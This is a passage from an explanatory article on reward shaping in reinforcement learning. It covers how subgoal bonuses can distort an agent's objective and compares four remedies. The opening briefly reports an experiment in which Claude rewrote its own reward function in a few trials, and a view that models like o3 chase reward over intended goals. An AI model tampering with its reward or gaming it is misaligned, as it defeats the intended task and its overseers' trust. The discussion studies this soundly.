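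The follow-up's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The low rate is evidence that Claude rarely tampers with its reward, but a model can also choose ordinary actions because they earn reward, and Turner concedes that nobody has a reliable test for that. One reply to the follow-up takes a middle position. It says that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task", but that their idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

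Turner's account seems better for small game agents, which have no concept of reward. The question is still open for language models, and the answer affects what happens when the bonus is removed. A model that calls tools out of habit will probably keep calling them, while a model that seeks reward may stop as soon as it can detect that calls no longer earn it.

### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

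An agent can also carry a rewarded habit into situations where the reward never applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a sharp rise in mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for following ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers with these words higher. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

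This was a reward for style, not a capped bonus for a subgoal, but it shows that limiting when a reward applies doesn't limit where the behaviour appears. A habit like this could also outlast its reward, because a model's answers can end up in later training data. OpenAI found many examples with the creature words in the data it had used for GPT-5.5's supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so the increase doesn't show whether removing the reward alone would have been enough. To fix the problem, OpenAI eventually removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data.

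### Making the subgoal useless or costly

To separate a skill, a habit and a goal, researchers can put the agent in a situation where the subgoal no longer helps and see whether it still pursues it. For the key, the predictions are roughly these:

| Test level, with no bonus | Skill | Habit | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked, familiar layout | Fetches the key | Fetches the key | Fetches the key |
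| Door open, familiar layout | Skips the key | Fetches the key | Fetches the key |
| Door open, key in a new place | Skips the key | Follows the old route or gets stuck | Finds the new place and fetches the key |

The first row tests whether the agent can still do the task. Without this test, an agent that skips the key because it can no longer do the task would look like one that has learned when keys are useful. The agent must also be able to see that the door is open, since otherwise fetching the key is a sensible precaution.

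*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used the same approach to separate two possible goals in CoinRun. Its agent might have learned to move right or to go to the end wall, where the coin always stood in training. The researchers made the wall passable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates value gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so anyone relying on those estimates alone would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

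The same paper also gives a calculation for telling a goal from a habit. It compares how likely the agent's moves would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely they would be if it were pursuing none. In a small grid, a policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually have to judge whether an agent has a goal from well-chosen test levels.

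Varying how many extra steps the key requires shows how strong the agent's attachment to it is. Suppose the agent trained with a bonus of 0.2, an exit reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, and the key is as far away as the exit. With the bonus, fetching an unnecessary key is worthwhile if it adds at most 22 steps, because $1 - 0.99^{22}$ is just under 0.2. Without the bonus, no detour is worthwhile. An agent that still accepts detours of 15 steps but refuses detours of 30 is behaving much as if the bonus were still there. An agent that accepts detours of 60 steps either has a stronger attachment than the bonus alone would explain or can't judge distances.

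With a language model, researchers could make a tool return the original image unchanged, or subtract a small amount from the score for each call and tell the model so. A model that has learned a skill should soon stop calling a tool that does nothing, but a model that seeks reward would also stop once it knew that calls lowered its score. To tell the two apart, researchers would need questions where a call improves the answer but lowers the score. A model that still made the call would be putting the answer ahead of the reward.

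## Ways to reduce or remove the change in objective

A designer who wants the guidance of a subgoal bonus without the change in objective has four main options: subtract the bonus again within the episode, fade it out during training, train a separate policy that never receives it, or make it so small that the agent gives up little task reward to collect it.

### Repaying the bonus with interest

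A flag potential takes the bonus back through a small running charge and a final deduction. A simpler scheme gives the bonus in full and subtracts it on the last step of the episode. With a discount factor below 1, the deduction has to grow with the delay. If the agent earns $b$ at step $\tau$ and the episode ends at step $T$, the deduction has to be

$$\frac{b}{\gamma^{T-\tau}}.$$

Discounted to the start of the episode, this is $b\gamma^{\tau-1}$, which is exactly what the bonus was worth.

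In the two-key example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a key bonus of 5, the far key was the better choice under the specified objective.

| | Near key | Far key |
|---|---|---|
| Total with the bonus and no repayment | 7.64 | 7.15 |
| Total if the code subtracts 5 at the exit | 6.07 | 5.22 |
| Corrected deduction at the exit | 14.34 | 8.47 |
| Total with the corrected deduction | 3.14 | 3.87 |

Subtracting 5 still leaves the near key ahead. Only the corrected deduction restores the right order.

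*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) turns this correction into a general method called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The method is meant for intrinsic rewards, such as rewards for novelty, which often depend on everything the agent has done so far. PBIM leaves these rewards unchanged until the last step, then subtracts their corrected total.

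The proof considers an agent partway through an episode. The deduction still to come for its past bonuses has the same present value whatever the agent does next, and any future bonus will be cancelled by its own deduction. Neither past nor future bonuses therefore affect which action is best now, so the best policies stay the same. The argument requires that the added reward at each step doesn't depend on later actions. A once-per-episode bonus meets this condition because its flag records only past events.

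In a longer paper, Forbes and colleagues extended PBIM to generalized reward matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when each bonus falls due. Let $F_t$ be the added reward at step $t$, and let $m_{t,i}$ be the share of the reward from step $i$ that the agent repays at step $t$. The agent then receives

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i \le t} \gamma^{\,i-t} F_i\, m_{t,i}.$$

The shares for each reward must add up to 1, and the agent can't repay a reward before earning it. Every schedule that meets these conditions preserves the best policies. PBIM repays the whole reward on the last step. A flag potential corresponds to repaying a share of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ at $k$ steps after the bonus and the remainder at the end. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM and policy-preserving potential-based shaping cover the same set of added rewards, so GRM only makes the timing easier to choose.

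### Why the timing of the repayment matters

Forbes and colleagues tested several schedules on the 8-by-8 key-and-door grid with a limit of 640 steps. They added a reward of $\alpha/n$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has visited its current square in the episode, counted separately with and without the key. This reward shrinks with each repeat visit but is not capped at once per episode.

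The table shows the average episode length after training, with the millions of training steps until convergence in brackets. Shorter episodes are better.

| Added reward | γ = 0.99, α = 0.005 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95) | never converged |
| Visit reward, no repayment | 37.3 (1.46) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| Repayment on the last step | 37.1 (2.29) | never converged |
| Repayment on the last step, average subtracted | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
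| Repayment after 10 steps | 37.4 (1.01) | 37.6 (1.18) |
| Repayment after 1 step | 36.2 (5.39) | 35.7 (5.86) |

The visit reward did little harm in the left column because waiting lost more reward than it earned. Next to the exit, one wait loses the agent 0.01 and earns it at most 0.0025. In the right column, a wait loses only 0.005, and the first three waits on a square earn 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063. The agent therefore gains by waiting, which is consistent with its average of 62 steps.

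Repayment on the last step removes that incentive, but the agent never learned the task in the right column. Forbes and colleagues suggest that this is because the added rewards are positive until the last step, which is strongly negative, so an agent may learn to assign low values to states near the end, including those near the exit. Subtracting the running average of the added reward from every step before the last reduces this effect, because a typical step and the final step then both average about zero.

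A key bonus can cause the same problem. With a bonus of 0.2, an exit reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the deduction exceeds the exit reward if the agent takes more than 160 steps to get from the key to the exit, so its first success could end with a negative reward. After 500 steps the deduction is about 30. Running out of time later would bring an even larger deduction, but an untrained agent has not learned that.

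The coming deduction is also hard to predict because it depends on how long ago the agent picked up the key, which the flag doesn't record. Under a flag potential, the remaining deductions always have a present value of $b$, so the flag is enough to predict that value. This is a good reason to prefer a flag potential for a simple capped bonus, although Forbes and colleagues didn't compare the two.

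Waiting longer to subtract the added reward also has an advantage, because an agent that loses the reward after one step may quickly learn that it is worthless and stop following it. Subtracting it after ten steps gave the fastest learning in the table, but the best delay depends on the task. Forbes and colleagues also trained agents to walk along a cliff edge, where the shortest safe route took 13 moves and the agent didn't need the added novelty reward. Agents with a one-step delay consistently found that route in ten runs, while the ten-step version, which had learned fastest on the key-and-door grid, took noticeably longer routes. The grid results also seem to come from one training run per setting, so small differences between the schedules mean little.

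Deducting the bonus by the end of an attempt doesn't help when the algorithm scores only whole attempts without discounting, as basic GRPO does. The bonus and the deduction add up to zero before the update, so the agent learns the same thing it would have learned without either.

### Language-model scores as a potential

Instead of writing a potential by hand, a designer can have a language model estimate the agent's progress. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose this for agents that follow a written plan. The model lists subgoals and then scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to finishing the current one. The potential $\Phi(s,g)$ is this score for state $s$ and subgoal $g$, multiplied by a constant $c$. The shaping reward is

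$$\gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g).$$

Hounwanou and colleagues use a theorem by Ng and colleagues to conclude that even badly wrong scores leave the best policies unchanged. Their proof covers tasks that never end and assumes that the potentials of successive steps cancel. But in the formula as written, the potentials don't cancel when the subgoal changes.

Suppose $c = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. When the agent picks up the key, the score for that subgoal rises from 0 to 1, and the agent receives 0.18. The next subgoal is opening the door, for which the score is still 0. The next step should subtract the key's potential of 0.2, but it subtracts the door's potential of 0 instead. The agent therefore keeps the 0.18, just as it would keep a capped bonus.

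The terms cancel again if the first one uses the new subgoal, $g'$, so that the reward is $\gamma\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g)$. But the potential would then drop each time the agent finished a subgoal. Adding $c$ to the potential for every finished subgoal, much as Okudo and Yamada do, would prevent that drop. The code also has to set the potential to zero when an episode ends.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result numerically on a task with three states. The best policy stayed the same under four potentials, one of them with values 10 to 20 times the size of the task reward. The check didn't include a change of subgoal, and it didn't cancel the potential of the final state. For example, with a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a value of 0.71 at the start, although full cancellation would give 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The remaining 0.81 didn't change the best policy, but a potential of −2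 in the final state and 0 elsewhere would make never finishing the task the better choice.

The training experiment didn't test the shaping reward, which was switched off because it needed about two language-model calls per step and would have taken weeks on the available hardware. Instead, the agent received the current subgoal as an extra input on a 6-by-6 key-and-door grid. It succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO. Each method had only three short runs and the confidence intervals overlapped, so we can conclude little from this difference.

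The program never registered a finished subgoal because its trigger checked for phrases about picking up objects or unlocking the door, while the language model had written instructions such as "Turn left to face east again". The agent therefore received the first subgoal as input for the whole episode. A mathematically correct potential would not have fixed this trigger.

### Fading the bonus out

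The designer can also multiply all the bonuses by a weight $\lambda$ that falls from 1 to 0 during training. At weight $\lambda$ the total cap is $\lambda C$, so the limit on lost return shrinks with it. When the weight reaches zero, the training reward is the specified objective. Forbes and colleagues point out that under PIES, an earlier method of this kind, the agent has to do part of its training without guidance.

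A weight that falls but never reaches zero doesn't give this guarantee. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses a decaying weight in ADMIRE, a method for training agents to operate Android apps. A language model extracts milestones from a successful attempt, such as clicking the search button, and revises them when the agent finds a better route. The agent must reach the milestones in order, and each counts once. But in failed attempts, the agent also earns a reward at every step in proportion to the share of milestones it reached, so the scheme doesn't rely only on capped bonuses.

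The weight starts at 0.3 and falls by 1% per epoch (one round of training). After 150 epochs it is still about 0.07, or 22% of its starting value.

With GRPO, even a large reduction in the weight on milestone rewards may have no effect on some updates, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the reduction. When every attempt in a group succeeds and only the milestone rewards differ, those rewards influence training as strongly at a weight of 0.07 as at 0.3, and their influence disappears only at zero.

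ADMIRE raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model to 44.0% on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks. Training with only the outcome reward gave 39.7%, about five fewer tasks. When Zheng and colleagues kept the weight constant instead of letting it decay, success didn't fall, and on a second benchmark, MobileMiniWob++, it rose slightly from 61.1% to 62.0%.

They attribute this to the revised milestones, which keep matching the agent's best route. That makes sense for milestones on the way to the goal. A key beside an open door is a harder case because the bonus leads the agent away from its best route, and these experiments don't test whether fading would fix that.

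On the Kimi website, the developers describe training Kimi K2.5 with two auxiliary rewards and reducing the weights of both rewards to zero over the course of training. The rewards are for Agent Swarm, a system introduced in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), in which a model called the orchestrator divides a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time. The first reward encourages the orchestrator to create sub-agents, since it otherwise tends to fall back on a single agent. The second rewards completed subtasks, because the orchestrator could otherwise earn the first reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly.

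*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats this as an unusually clear example of temporary guidance, but notes that the public material has too little detail for others to reproduce the training. It also describes the parallelism reward as a reward for real speed-up over working serially, while Kimi's description emphasises creating sub-agents, which an orchestrator can do without saving time. In either case, removing the reward ends the incentive, but the orchestrator may keep creating more sub-agents than it needs.

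The same thing can happen in the detour example, where a key bonus of 2 made the agent take a route with an 80% success rate instead of 95%. The direct route becomes better again once the fading bonus drops below 1.5, at $\lambda = 0.75$. By then the agent might be fetching the key in 99% of its attempts, so a group of eight attempts would include a direct one only about 8% of the time. Since both routes usually succeed, many of the groups that did include one would still give no evidence that the direct route is better.

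The final objective is therefore correct, but the agent may keep the behaviour it has already learned, as the continued tool calls in ToolsRL suggest. The agent is more likely to find the direct route if its choices stay somewhat random until well after the bonus has gone. It also makes sense to start the fade once the agent can reliably complete the task, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

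### A second learner without the bonus

The two-learner method of Cipollone and colleagues can also remove the effect of a bonus from the final policy. It trains an explorer and a task learner together. At each step, the explorer chooses an action, with some randomness, and learns from the reward with the bonus included. The task learner learns from the same step without the bonus. After training, the designer keeps the task learner's policy and discards the explorer.

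The task learner needs an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn the best policy from actions chosen by a different policy. Q-learning works because its update uses the value of the best next action, whatever the explorer does next. Standard PPO and GRPO are unsuitable because they learn from their own recent attempts.

Cipollone and colleagues prove that the task learner converges to the best policy as experience accumulates, as long as the explorer keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't depend on the form of the added reward, so it would also cover a capped bonus. The task learner wouldn't need the flags as inputs, because the task reward doesn't depend on them.

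The experiments used a potential without a final repayment instead of a capped bonus. Each square's potential was the value of its room on a simplified map, in which the agent moves directly from room to room. In a grid with eight rooms, the two-learner method converged in reasonable time, but ordinary Q-learning didn't. The same potential with a final repayment was noticeably less effective.

When Cipollone and colleagues added nonexistent passages to the map, including one leading straight to the goal, the agent took longer to learn but still found the right policy. The method also sped up learning for a simulated robot controlled by a neural network. The convergence guarantee doesn't automatically extend to that case, because off-policy learning with a neural network may not converge.

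The main drawback is that the task learner depends on the explorer for its data. In the detour example, an explorer with a bonus of 2 would head for the key and rarely try the direct route. Q-learning can combine parts of a route from different episodes, so no single episode has to cover the whole direct route. But the explorer still has to visit that route often enough for the task learner to learn that it succeeds more often than the detour.

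The designer could collect more of this data by letting the task learner choose the actions in some episodes. The designer needs separate test episodes in any case, because the explorer's success rate doesn't measure how well the final policy works.

### Choosing the cap from an acceptable loss

The simplest remedy is to keep the bonus and limit its size. The best policy with bonuses loses at most $C$ in true return, so the designer can choose the largest acceptable loss of expected return and set $C$ no higher.

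In the undiscounted detour example, the exit is worth 10. If the designer is willing to lose two percentage points of success, the acceptable loss is 0.2, so $C$ should be at most 0.2. A level with four subgoals could then have a bonus of 0.05 for each. If the key is the only subgoal and earns the full 0.2, the detour is worth 8.2 and the direct route 9.5, so the best policy ignores the key and the bonus causes no loss.

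If the designer accepted a loss of 2 instead, the agent would take the detour and succeed 15 percentage points less often. To apply this rule, the designer needs to know only how much success is worth, not what hazards are near the key.

However, a small bonus may not provide enough guidance. Zheng and colleagues tried different starting weights for their milestone reward. On AndroidWorld, the success rate rose from 39.7% with a weight of zero to 44.0% with a weight of 0.3, stayed high through 0.75 and declined at 0.9. On MobileMiniWob++, the best weight was 0.45. These weights aren't values of $C$, because the agent can earn part of the reward at many steps. But the best weights were well above zero, so a cap that guarantees a negligible loss could be too small to help.

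The cap also limits only the loss of the best policy, so the designer has to check what the trained agent does. The training log should record task success separately from bonus income. In the detour example with a bonus of 2, the averages would be:

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 80% |
| Task return | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Bonus income | 0 | 2.0 |
| Training return | 9.5 | 10.0 |

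If the agent switches from the direct route to the detour, its training return rises, so it seems to be improving. The separate figures show that its success rate has fallen and its bonus income has risen. About 100 test episodes before the switch and 100 after it would usually be enough to detect a 15-point drop in success rate. Detecting a drop from 95% to 93% would take more than 1,000 episodes each time.

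If the agent has taken the detour from the start, there is no drop to detect, so the designer needs a comparison, such as a second agent trained without the bonus. If the task is too hard to learn without a bonus, the comparison could be an agent trained with a much smaller bonus or with one of the other three remedies.

### The four remedies compared

A designer could combine these remedies, for example by choosing a modest cap and then fading the bonus to zero. The cap would limit the possible loss from the start, and the fading would remove the incentive by the end.

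| Remedy | Guarantee | Learning speed | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay within the episode | The best policies stay the same, if the code corrects for discounting and collects the repayment however the episode ends | Can be much faster than with no bonus, but a badly timed repayment can prevent learning | The discount factor, when each episode ends and a suitable repayment schedule |
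| Fade to zero | The final training reward is the specified objective, but the agent may keep its old behaviour | Full guidance early in training and none at the end | When the agent can manage without the bonus |
| Train a second learner | The task learner converges to the best policy, given a suitable off-policy algorithm and enough varied experience | Full guidance for the explorer, but the task learner may lack data on routes without a bonus | How to keep the explorer trying alternatives |
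| Limit the total cap | The best policy with bonuses loses at most C in true return | Guidance throughout training, but possibly too weak to help | The largest acceptable loss, measured in expected return |
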